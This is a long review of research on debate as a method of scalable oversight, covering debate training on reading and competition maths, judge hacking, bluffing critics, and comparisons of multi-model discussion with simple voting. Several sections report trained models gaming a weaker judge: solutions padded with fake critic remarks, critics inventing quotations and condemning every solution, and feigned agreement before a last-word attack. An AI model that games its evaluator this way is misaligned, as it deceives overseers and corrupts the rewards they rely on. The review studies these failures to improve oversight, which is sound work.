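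The protocol in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* tolerates human error on only a small share of questions, and Wei Dai asked in the comments how to decide the size of that share. The people in these experiments were still wrong about 40% of the time after a debate, and the best juries about 35% of the time. They were untrained, and the protocol would give them much simpler questions, so their error rate under it could be far lower. But nobody in these studies was looking for the questions people get wrong, and Carro and colleagues' debaters argued for statements the researchers had assigned. A debater trained to win could choose which statements to defend, so testing juries against one would come much closer to the danger that Voudouris and colleagues describe.

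## Does training models to win debates make their answers more accurate?

Training models to win debates can make their answers more accurate in competition mathematics. In two studies from 2026, models trained with reinforcement learning to win debates before a weaker judge solved more problems than models trained on the judge's verdicts alone. One study's gain was about two percentage points, and the other's came from a single set of runs. In both studies, the critic also learned to win with bad arguments.

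Training is a harder test of debate than prompting. When researchers prompt two models to debate, the judge makes whatever mistakes their arguments happen to cause. In training, a model makes thousands of attempts, and each one that the judge wrongly rewards makes similar attempts more likely. Suppose a model solves 70% of its problems, and the judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones, so the model's average reward is 0.69. If it learns to solve 80% of the problems, its reward rises to 0.76. If it instead learns a confident tone that makes the judge accept 80% of wrong solutions, its reward rises to 0.87, a gain more than twice as large, but its accuracy stays at 70%. This is called judge hacking, and an opponent is supposed to prevent it by exposing the trick.

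### Trained debaters and hidden stories

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to report, in 2024, that training debaters made a judge more accurate. They trained Llama3-8B, a small open model, to debate questions about QuALITY stories that the judge hadn't read. The model first learned to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. It then wrote two versions of each speech, and the researchers played out the debate from each. Training favoured the version that left the judge more confident in the debater's side, whether or not that side was correct.

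The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version that had only imitated transcripts. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on 433 questions, with a reported p-value below one in a million. A 4-point difference couldn't produce a p-value that low with one debate per question, so the calculation presumably pools many debates about the same questions.

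The researchers also trained consultants to persuade the same judge without an opponent. This training raised the share of their assigned answers that the judge accepted from 36% to 50%, but did not make the judge more accurate. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debate, 75% with double consultancy, 72% with ensembled consultancy and 68% with ordinary consultancy.

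After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story and the consultant quoted 70% fewer, although the consultant's drop was barely significant. Nearly all (98%) of what the trained consultant quoted in its second speech repeated its first. GPT-4o, which had not been part of the training, then judged the same transcripts. The debaters' success with GPT-4o closely matched their success with the training judge (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so they had apparently learned what worked on one particular judge.

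An earlier attempt at Anthropic was less successful. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan trained debaters based on Claude 2 and found that they became more convincing, but the judge's accuracy didn't clearly rise with their skill. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% after Radhakrishnan trained the judge on questions with known answers. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67% after the same training, so the trained judge probably became better at reading arguments. Developers can only train a judge this way on questions whose answers they know.

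Neither study shows whether debate makes a model's own answers more accurate, because the researchers told each debater which answer to defend. And quoting more of the story helps mainly when the judge can't read the story.

### Training on mathematics with a weaker judge

The August 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues did measure the model's own answers. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both proposer and critic, with different instructions for each role. They used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge and left it unchanged throughout. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition, and the team kept half of them for testing. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The trained model's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

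The team compared four kinds of training. In the table, *r* is the share of eight separate verdicts that went in the proposer's favour.

| Training | What the judge reads | Proposer's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo (RLAIF) | The solution | *r* | No critic |
| Debate with a critique | The solution and a critique | *r* | 1 − *r* |
| Debate with a rebuttal | The solution, a critique and the proposer's reply | *r* for both turns | 1 − *r* |
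| Known answers (RLVR) | No judge | 1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0 | No critic |

The main comparison is between solo training, which reached an accuracy of 0.7263 at its best point, and debate with a critique, which reached 0.7474 at its best. RLVR reached 0.7730, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between solo training and RLVR [(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263)].

The team estimates a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher than solo training's, but says this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison is based on three solo runs and four debate runs, and the debate runs differed in their word limits or instructions.

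Comparing peak accuracy also makes solo training look better than it would be in practice, because the team needed the known answers to find the peak. A developer without those answers would see only the reward, which kept rising in the solo runs after accuracy had started to fall.

The judge's MCC, which measures how well it tells right solutions from wrong ones, fell steadily during solo training. During debate training it stayed level for much longer, and accuracy plateaued instead of falling. Kenton and colleagues rightly consider this stability more important than the two-point gain.

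### What the models learned

The solo model learned to write comments in its solutions as if it were the judge or the critic. It did this in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them at 60%. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order from 1 to 9, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. How many typing orders are possible after lunch? The solo model reasoned that each of the first seven letters is either still in the pile or already typed, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and it assumed that letter 9 always comes next. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others are done. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there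 are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, so the correct total is 704. The judge accepted the model's solution, which was padded with remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws", although Bob, the critic, took no part in solo training.

With debate, the proposer didn't develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. One problem asked for the smallest possible value of an expression involving three positive numbers. The proposer answered about 15.86, close enough to the true minimum of about 15.97 that the mistake would have been easy to miss. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that the answer relied on a value no such numbers can produce, and the judge worked through the algebra and agreed.

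The critic had two main strategies. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or not justified, which convinced the judge, and it objected to ambiguities in the question, such as whether the numbers had to be real. Objections about ambiguity sometimes won a few of the eight verdicts but rarely a majority.

Judge hacking may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on a fifth of the data, the models trained with RLVR did much worse on new problems than on the ones they had trained on. The reward that models earned from a judge carried over much better. Kenton and colleagues explain that a trick that fools the judge on one problem will often fool it on the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the problem. If so, a small number of tasks that reward cheating could affect a model's behaviour on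 many others.

The team used a quarter of the solo runs' learning rate for debate, which makes the result harder to interpret. Each training step changed the debate model less, and this alone could delay judge hacking. The three solo runs differed only in their random seeds, so they can't show how much of the delay came from slower learning. Slower learning is a less obvious explanation for debate's higher peak, but a solo run at the lower rate would be a worthwhile check.

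Debate also did better than two simpler attempts to protect the judge. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions, and the model learned to hack the judge faster than in ordinary solo training. In the other, the model had to write its solution as short numbered steps, and its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

### When the judge is weaker still

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. The solo model hacked this judge very quickly. Debate with a critique did better, and debate with a rebuttal did best, in both the judge's MCC and the proposer's accuracy. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge did with a critique alone.

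The rebuttal made no difference in preliminary runs with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals barely changed judges' verdicts in debates without training, but in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) they declined to conclude that rebuttals would be useless in training. The result with the weakened judge supports that caution.

The arguments were unimpressive. In debates before the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the question. The proposer's rebuttals used capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it read a rebuttal, perhaps because the rebuttal gave it a reason to doubt the critic.

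### Why the critic needs a word limit

The positive results depend on keeping the critiques short. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour long arguments. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length.

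All three word limits produced about the same accuracy, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and occasionally dominated. The team thinks debate training probably produces judge hacking unless something restrains the players. A short limit may also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

The team knew the correct answers, so it could see that accuracy had collapsed. On a task without known answers, a developer might notice the critic winning nearly every time and take that as a useful warning. But if the critic won only somewhat too often, the developer would have no obvious way to tell whether the critic was cheating or the solutions were bad.

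Debate also takes more training steps to reach its peak, because its learning rate is lower and half of each batch goes to the critic. Extra steps wouldn't have helped solo training catch up, though, because its accuracy was already falling. Training two roles makes the software more complicated. Because one model plays both roles, learning one may interfere with learning the other, but using two separate models would double the memory.

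### Better answers from a judge that got worse

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. Qwen3-30B was the proposer and critic, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The problems were the harder ones in MATH, a collection of competition math questions. In one version, the critic responded once to the solution. In the other, the proposer then answered the critique and the critic responded again.

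In both versions, the proposer's final accuracy was between those of solo training and RLVR, as the team had hoped. With a stronger judge, a copy of the debaters' model, the methods produced similar final accuracy because that judge could already recognise nearly all correct solutions when training began.

But in the longer version, the weak judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it began rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, whether or not it had found a mistake. It also learned to agree with the proposer at first and then attack the solution in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their game, which rewarded the critic only for rejections and gave it the last word.

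The proposer could keep improving even as the judge got worse because training compares several attempts at the same problem and favours those that get a higher reward than the others. Suppose 800 of 1,000 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge is right only 35% of the time, but a correct solution is still four times as likely as a wrong one to be rewarded, so training favours correct solutions. If the critic won every time, all the rewards would be zero and the proposer would learn nothing.

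The two studies therefore differ less than their main findings suggest.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard enough to leave plenty of room to improve | Mostly within the model's ability already |
| Length of a critique | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens, roughly 550 words |
| Last word | The critic, or the proposer if there is a rebuttal | The critic |
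| Measure of the judge | MCC | Share of verdicts that were right |
| The judge during training | Stable for much longer than in solo training | Much worse in the longer version |
| The proposer's accuracy | Higher than solo, then level | Higher than solo with the weak judge |

The length of the critiques is probably the most important difference. When Kenton and colleagues removed their limit on length, their critic also dominated. Speaking last can't fully explain this, because their critic also spoke last in the main experiment, though it had only one turn and couldn't pretend to agree first.

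Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the difficulty of the problems. Qwen3-30B could solve most of the MATH problems before training, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to work within that limit. A critic also has fewer real mistakes to find when most solutions are correct, so bluffing is often its only way to win.

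The small size of the study by Wells and colleagues creates more uncertainty than the difference in measures. The judge rejected correct solutions increasingly often, which is clear evidence of hacking by either measure. But the published comparison uses one random seed, and the team spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than for solo training. They describe the results as signs of life.

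### Choosing the best of many attempts

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a cheaper approximation in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). The group generated many solutions and critiques and selected the ones that did best with the judge. The researchers could apply this selection to the proposer, the critic or both, which let them measure the effect of improving each side separately.

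For each question, a model writes a pool of solutions and a pool of critiques for each solution. The judge reads each solution-critique pair and gives a probability that the solution is right. The tree below is an invented example with three solutions and two critiques of each.

| Solution | Judge's score with no critique | With critique 1 | With critique 2 | Average | If the critic picks the stronger of two draws |
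|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.575 |
| B (wrong) | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.225 |
| C (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The critic first draws two critiques at random, possibly the same one twice, and keeps the one that leaves the solution with the lower score. It keeps the stronger critique three times in four, so Solution B's value is 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.225.

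The proposer then draws two solutions in the same way and keeps the one with the higher value. In a pool of *N* solutions, the chance that the best of *n* draws is the solution ranked *k*th from the bottom is

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

With three solutions and two draws, the top-scoring solution is selected 56% of the time, the middle one 33% and the bottom one 11%. Without a critic, B scores highest and A, the correct solution, scores second, so accuracy is 33%, the same as picking at random. With an ordinary critic (the "average" column), A scores highest and accuracy rises to 56%. Choosing stronger critiques swaps B and C but leaves A at the top, so accuracy stays at 56%.

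The real experiment produced much the same pattern. The main debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which answered "yes" or "no". The 28 questions covered programming, the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The researchers picked questions that Sonnet got right in at most 60% of attempts. Each question had 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, at a cost of about $500.

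When the researchers selected solutions with no critic, accuracy on the puzzles rose by about 20 percentage points. On the programming questions, the selected solutions convinced the judge more often but were correct less often, so selection led to judge hacking even without training. Adding a critic prevented this and generally improved accuracy. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on the programming questions and puzzles, but reduced it on the formal proofs.

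A debate also contains more text than a single solution, so the researchers gave the proposer extra thinking tokens to match the longest transcript. Debate still did better on the programming questions and puzzles. On the formal proofs, extra thinking helped more than debate did. The researchers suggest that these proofs depend mainly on long, continuous reasoning.

Selecting stronger critiques made no detectable difference to accuracy. A merely competent critic may be enough, but the test was weak. It used few questions and a limited pool of critiques, so the estimates become noisier as selection gets stricter. The researchers say they can't tell whether selecting critiques helps, has no effect or hurts.

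The results for individual questions suggest why the average effect was small. Stronger critiques helped when the critic could find a specific input on which a program failed. One program had to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a branching path, and it used a formula fitted to a single example. A weak critique reported that the formula matched several small cases, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique reported that for two branches of length one, the answer was 4 but the formula gave 6, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

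The correct value is 5. The first move reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes another four moves on average. So the critic had found an input that proved the program wrong, but it had also miscalculated. The judge reached the right verdict for a partly wrong reason, and it had little chance to check because it had to answer in a single word. However, when the researchers let a judge reason first on the programming questions, their conclusions about selecting critiques and rebuttals didn't change.

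A follow-up comment on the study compares two ways of using extra critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while picking the most damaging critique added very little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal. On this evidence, much of the critic's value comes from giving the judge several opinions, and less from having an opponent that tries to win.

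### Does the critic have to learn too?

The results from Arcadia Alignment conflict with a finding by Kenton and colleagues, whose preliminary runs trained the proposer with a fixed critic. This did no better than solo training, or did worse, so they concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer.

The two results may differ because choosing the best of ten attempts puts much less pressure on the judge than a full training run. A proposer that trains for long enough against a fixed critic could learn what that critic always misses and use it on every problem. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that selecting answers to one question at a time can't reproduce this. The researchers also turned off their debaters' private reasoning to save money, so critics often listed several false flaws before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious.

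But Kenton and colleagues report few details of their runs with a fixed critic, so the difference could also come from the particular model they used. A better test would train two proposers under the same word limit, one against a fixed copy of the critic and the other against a critic that keeps learning. If the proposer trained against the fixed critic did as well, developers could avoid much of the cost and instability of training two players, but there would be less reason to think that debate works because of competition.

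### Does a misleading critic matter?

After training, developers would use only the proposer's first answer, so a critic that lies to the judge wouldn't be lying to users. In their post about the study, Kenton and colleagues argue that the critic should argue against every solution as strongly as it can, because the proposer then has to write solutions that hold up. They accept that the critic has an advantage, since it can read the solution before choosing its argument, and they think this makes the method conservative.

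Some of the evidence supports them. In the study by Wells and colleagues, the proposer improved despite the critic's unfounded attacks. Kenton and colleagues also told some critics to push the weakened judge towards the wrong verdict. These critics kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge's MCC worsened, but the proposer reached roughly the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debates with that judge.

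Kenton and colleagues also gave the proposer misleading instructions, telling it to hide a mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. Its accuracy started much lower, but it learned to ignore the instructions and solve the problems, because right answers were easier to defend. The same thing happened in solo training. The researchers call this a mild test, because a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to change than one that has only been told to.

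But bluffing could make the reward less accurate. If the judge rejects a correct solution because the critic used capital letters, the proposer gets the same reward as it would for a mistake. When this happens often enough, accuracy collapses, as it did without the word limit. With the limit, the critic may have too little space for the serious objections that the method depends on, and the post accepts that this could let subtle flaws through.

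Another experiment suggests that rewarding the critic for honesty wouldn't easily solve the problem. Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained the critic on problems with known answers. When they rewarded the critic for correctly saying whether a solution was right, it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly. It had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge rarely changed its verdict or because the verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

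Using one model as both proposer and critic carries a further risk. The post argues for accurate rewards partly because a model that gains from cheating in training may become more willing to cheat elsewhere. If the critic is rewarded for inventing quotations, the proposer that developers later use may also be more willing to cheat, because it is the same model. Discarding the critic's text doesn't undo that training, and measuring the accuracy of the model's maths answers can't reveal whether the problem has occurred. Using separate models would be more cautious, though it would take more memory.

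Debate training also assumes that both sides explore the strategies that could win and don't collude against the judge.

A misleading critic is probably a greater risk outside mathematics. A maths problem has one final answer, which the judge can sometimes work out for itself, as it did when it rejected some of the critic's bluffs. A judge reading a research plan has no such answer to check against, and may find it much harder to tell a merely plausible objection from a sound one. Kenton and colleagues propose training smaller models on such tasks and having a more powerful model, kept out of the training, score the results. The scores would be only as good as that model's judgement, but they could show whether the proposer's work gets worse as the critic learns to bluff.

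## Does discussion among models beat a simple vote?

When several language models answer the same question, letting them read one another's answers and revise their own is usually about as accurate as taking a vote on their first answers, and it uses more computation. Most of the improvement that researchers first credited to discussion comes from having several answers to vote on.

These results raise the question of what the same amount of computation used in judged debate would have achieved without any argument. Oversight studies often do not address this question.

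### The original comparison

In 2023, Du and colleagues tested discussion followed by a vote on six tasks, including chess moves and factual questions. They found that it beat a single model, whether that model reasoned step by step or reviewed its own answer. The final answers were also less likely to contain false claims that the models were unsure about.

A single answer from one model is a weak baseline for discussion, because three copies that each answer and then revise twice produce nine answers. *Self-consistency* is a simpler way to use extra answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) had one model reason through a question several times and kept the most common final answer. This improved accuracy for all four models in the study, without extra training or any exchange of arguments. A fair test therefore has to compare discussion with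 a vote among the same number of answers.

### Why a vote helps, and when it stops helping

Suppose five models answer a question independently and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

So the vote is right 68% of the time.

This calculation assumes that all questions are equally hard. Suppose instead that each model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, where the models that are wrong all give the same answer. A single model is still right 60% of the time on average, but a vote of five is right 99% of the time on the first half and 16% on the second, or 58% overall. The vote does slightly worse than a single model because it makes the most likely answer to each question even more likely to be chosen.

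More voters don't fix this. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the number of voters grows, the vote's error rate approaches the share of questions on which each voter is less than 50% likely to be right. In the example, that is half of them. (With more than two possible answers, the right one needs only to be the most common.)

As with a jury of judges, using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. If the correlation between two voters' errors is ρ, then *n* voters are worth about

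*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates. At that level, 30 estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem in a multiple-choice test. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A vote can also do worse than its average member. If three models are each wrong 40% of the time, and exactly two are wrong whenever any of them is, the vote is wrong 60% of the time. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that a vote's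 error rate is at most twice the average member's.

### Separating the discussion from the vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured how much of discussion's benefit was already present before the models exchanged any messages. The experiments used groups of five copies of a small open model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B. The seven benchmarks covered arithmetic, school maths, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common-sense question, and choosing the more helpful or less harmful of two texts.

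The experiments used three discussion formats, each run for two, three and five rounds. In the first, every model read all the others' answers. In the second, each model read only some of them. In the third, a central model collected the answers and wrote the updated answer. The table gives accuracy averaged over the seven benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.1% | 62.0% |
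| Vote on five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best discussion | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Worst discussion | 65.5% | 56.7% |

The comparison gives discussion two advantages. Discussion is represented by the best of its nine versions, chosen after the results were known, and even two rounds of revision take 15 answers, compared with five for the vote.

The arithmetic benchmark strongly affects the averages, though. With Qwen, the vote scored 99% on arithmetic and the best discussion 76%, but on the other six benchmarks the two were nearly level, at 73.2% and 73.4%. With Llama, the vote still led by about 2 points when arithmetic was excluded. The results are therefore better evidence that discussion adds nothing than that it does harm.

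Smaller tests with stronger models gave similar results. With three copies of GPT-4, the best discussion result was within a point of the vote on each of four benchmarks. But discussion beat the vote by about 2 points on medical questions when the researchers gave the Qwen copies different professional roles.

Choi and colleagues also found a possible reason why earlier results were more favourable to discussion. When they scored answers to the school maths problems with the answer-extraction program from the 2023 work, discussion beat the vote by 75.3% to 67.0%. In the same kind of experiment, when they told the models to write the final answer in a fixed format, the vote won by 94.0% to 88.7%. The older program missed many correct answers, so discussion may have scored higher with it because its answers were formatted more tidily.

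### Why reading other answers may not help

Choi and colleagues explain their results by describing each model's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The model picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to its count. If the right answer has a count of six and a wrong one has four, the model is right 60% of the time. After reading five answers, including its own, it adds one to the matching count for each.

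If all five models start with the same bag, three of the five answers will be right on average. The expected share of right tokens after the round is (6 + 3) / (10 + 5), which is still 60%. A lucky round with five right answers would raise it to 73%, and an unlucky one with a single right answer would lower it to 47%, but these changes cancel out on average. In symbols, if *p*ₜ is the model's belief in the right answer after round *t*, then

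E[*p*ₜ | beliefs after round *t* − 1] = *p*ₜ₋₁

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. A fair gambler's winnings are another example.

The result applies to each model's belief, but the final vote becomes slightly less accurate after discussion. In the bag example, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of reading, a new vote is right 67.5% of the time, because all five models have read the same answers and now tend to be wrong together.

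The theorem needs three assumptions:

- A model takes account only of which answers the others chose, so a good argument moves it no further than a bad one.
- Every answer counts equally, however confident its author is.
- The average belief of the models it reads, itself included, equals its own belief. This is true when identical copies all read one another, but can fail when each reads only some of the others.

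The theorem's result depends mainly on the first assumption, which removes the main reason for discussion. The theorem explains why discussion fails to beat a vote if models only count how many others gave each answer, but it doesn't show that models must behave this way. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this theorem with a 2025 theorem by Hu and others, in which the other models' answers provide evidence about the concepts behind a question. Under the 2025 theorem's assumptions, discussion can beat the vote.

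Real models fit the martingale only roughly. The Qwen copies' average accuracy stayed almost flat on most benchmarks, but on formal logic it fell from 49% in the first round to 40% in the fifth.

### Giving better answers more weight

If discussion is as likely to move models towards wrong answers as right ones, the obvious remedy is to favour the right ones. Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop models from abandoning correct answers, which raised Qwen's average to between 82% and 84%. Because no answer key is available in real use, they also tried nudging models towards the majority answer. This improved on ordinary discussion but averaged at most 76.3%, still just below the plain vote.

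Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, changed debate in two ways. They sampled ten answers and started the discussion with the five that differed most, to make it more likely that the right answer was included. They also trained the models to give each answer a confidence score from 0 to 10 and to use the others' scores. If confident answers are right more often, the expected belief in the right answer rises each round instead of staying flat.

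Averaged over eight reported scores, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.6% with a vote, 69.1% with ordinary discussion and 75.1% with both changes. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 68.1%, 66.5% and 70.6%. Some of the gain came from training alone. Without a reward for accurate confidence, models trained to combine varied starting answers averaged 73.1% (Qwen) and 69.3% (Llama).

The vote in this study used only five answers from an untrained model, while the improved method used ten candidates, several rounds of revision and training on questions with known answers. The 2.5-point gain therefore doesn't show that discussion makes better use of the same resources. Choosing varied answers can also make the right one harder to identify. If seven of ten answers are right and the other three all differ from each other, a varied set of five contains only two right answers. The models then have to work out which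 answer is best because they can no longer rely on its popularity.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained that ability directly. It adds a "private critique" to the bag model, in which a model reads the others' answers, checks their reasoning and adds tokens of its own. If it adds five tokens, four of them for the right answer, its expected belief in that answer rises from 60% to (6 + 3 + 4) / 20, or 65%. Later rounds help less because the bag is fuller, and the models' answers also become more alike.

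In training, a model solved a maths problem several times, then read two of its own solutions, usually with different answers, and tried again. It earned a reward for a correct final answer at each stage. The table shows the average accuracy of five copies of the model on four sets of competition problems, before and after one round of discussion.

| Model | Ordinary training: vote → discussion | Self-debate training: vote → discussion |
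|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% → 33.6% | 34.1% → 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% → 52.9% | 54.2% → 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% → 53.6% | 56.7% → 61.6% |

The 4.9-point gain for the largest model is good evidence that models can learn to use one another's reasoning, but the discussion used ten answers while the vote used only five. Liu and colleagues also took a vote from the same trained model with 32 answers on three of the problem sets and four on the other, which scored 65.0%. They did not compare the discussion with a vote of ten answers.

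### Giving up a right answer

Without such training, models often change their answers for poor reasons. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten different groups of three from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of discussion. On common-sense questions, all ten groups did worse after discussion, by 0.8 to 8 points. Seven of the ten did worse on general knowledge, and four did worse on school maths. The largest fall was from 40% to 28%, in a group of one Llama and two Mistrals.

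Many of the smaller differences could be chance, since each run used 100 questions. The changes of mind are more informative. Models moved from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and a model was most likely to drop a right answer when no other model in the group had given it. Telling the models that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers didn't reliably help, and in many cases they abandoned right answers more often.

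Switching to the majority's answer can be reasonable, because a model that disagrees with the majority is probably wrong more often than one that agrees. But the model can't distinguish a majority with a good argument from one with a shared misconception.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared models that revised their answers after reading other models' answers with models that were asked to revise without reading anything new. They used groups of ten identical models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on hard maths and science questions. In discussion, models adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, and conformity was high even when each model read only two others' answers. On up to 32% of questions, at least one model had the right answer but the group voted for a wrong one. Discussion used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone and was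 never meaningfully more accurate.

The set-up may cause some of the harm in studies like these. Bertalanič and Fortuna cut each model's reasoning to 140 tokens, about 100 words, before showing it to the others, which leaves little room to explain why an unpopular answer is right.

### Comparisons with equal budgets

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) report the largest equal-budget test in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. They ran 23 open models on sets of 100 questions and compared a three-round discussion among three copies of a model with a vote among nine separate answers. They chose smaller models because the strongest ones already answer nearly all such questions correctly, which leaves little room for either method to improve accuracy.

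| Task | One answer | Discussion | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School maths | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic knowledge | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

The difference between discussion and the vote is significant only for the common-sense result (p = 0.011). The two methods produced about the same amount of text, but discussion used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the models repeatedly processed one another's output.

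Discussion still did worse than a vote when teams mixed different models. In 80 teams of three models each, discussion scored 1.04 points lower than a vote among nine answers from the same three models (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61). Nearly all of discussion's benefit came with the first exchange of answers.

Unlike Wynn and colleagues, Ferreira and colleagues found more corrections than harmful changes. Mixed teams overturned 64% of their wrong first-round majorities, so discussion did help them correct errors, but spending the same computation on independent answers worked at least as well. The researchers also found that long discussions had exceeded, without warning, the amount of text some models could process. Before they fixed this, discussion appeared 1.8 points worse than the vote, and afterwards the gap was close to zero. Other studies with long transcripts may have the same fault.

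### Can anyone predict when discussion will help?

Even if discussion and voting are equally accurate on average, they may succeed on different questions. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) tried to predict which questions need discussion. They capped each method's output at 960 tokens per question. In their discussions, two copies of a model criticised each other's answers and a third call to the same model gave the verdict, so the method resembles judged debate, except that the judge is no weaker than the debaters.

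| Model and questions | One answer | Vote of three | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, multi-step reading | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, multi-step reading | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, school maths | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

No method won consistently. The one win for discussion is also hard to interpret because the methods had the same limit but didn't generate the same amount of text. On the reading questions, Llama typically wrote 518 tokens in a discussion and 26 for a vote.

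Choosing whichever of the three methods is right on each reading question could add about 14 points. Hu and colleagues treat this gain as room for improvement, but part of it is luck. Picking the best of three attempts after seeing the answers would raise the score even if all three came from the same method.

Using discussion only when all three first answers differed beat the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but neither gain was statistically significant. With Llama, the three answers differed on 74 reading questions. Discussion corrected the vote on 16 of these and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on only two, partly because the vote was rarely right on these questions. But limiting discussion to three-way splits would miss 31 of the 47 questions that discussion corrected, because at least two answers agreed on them. On 17 of those 31, the vote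 was unanimous.

The researchers also asked Llama to give one reason why each of its 127 unanimous answers might be wrong, and then to keep or change the answer. Llama changed all of them, including 66 that had been right, so the request was useless for finding mistakes. The wording may have pushed Llama to change its answers, so this doesn't prove that it would change its answer after any challenge.

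### What a vote can and cannot say about judged debate

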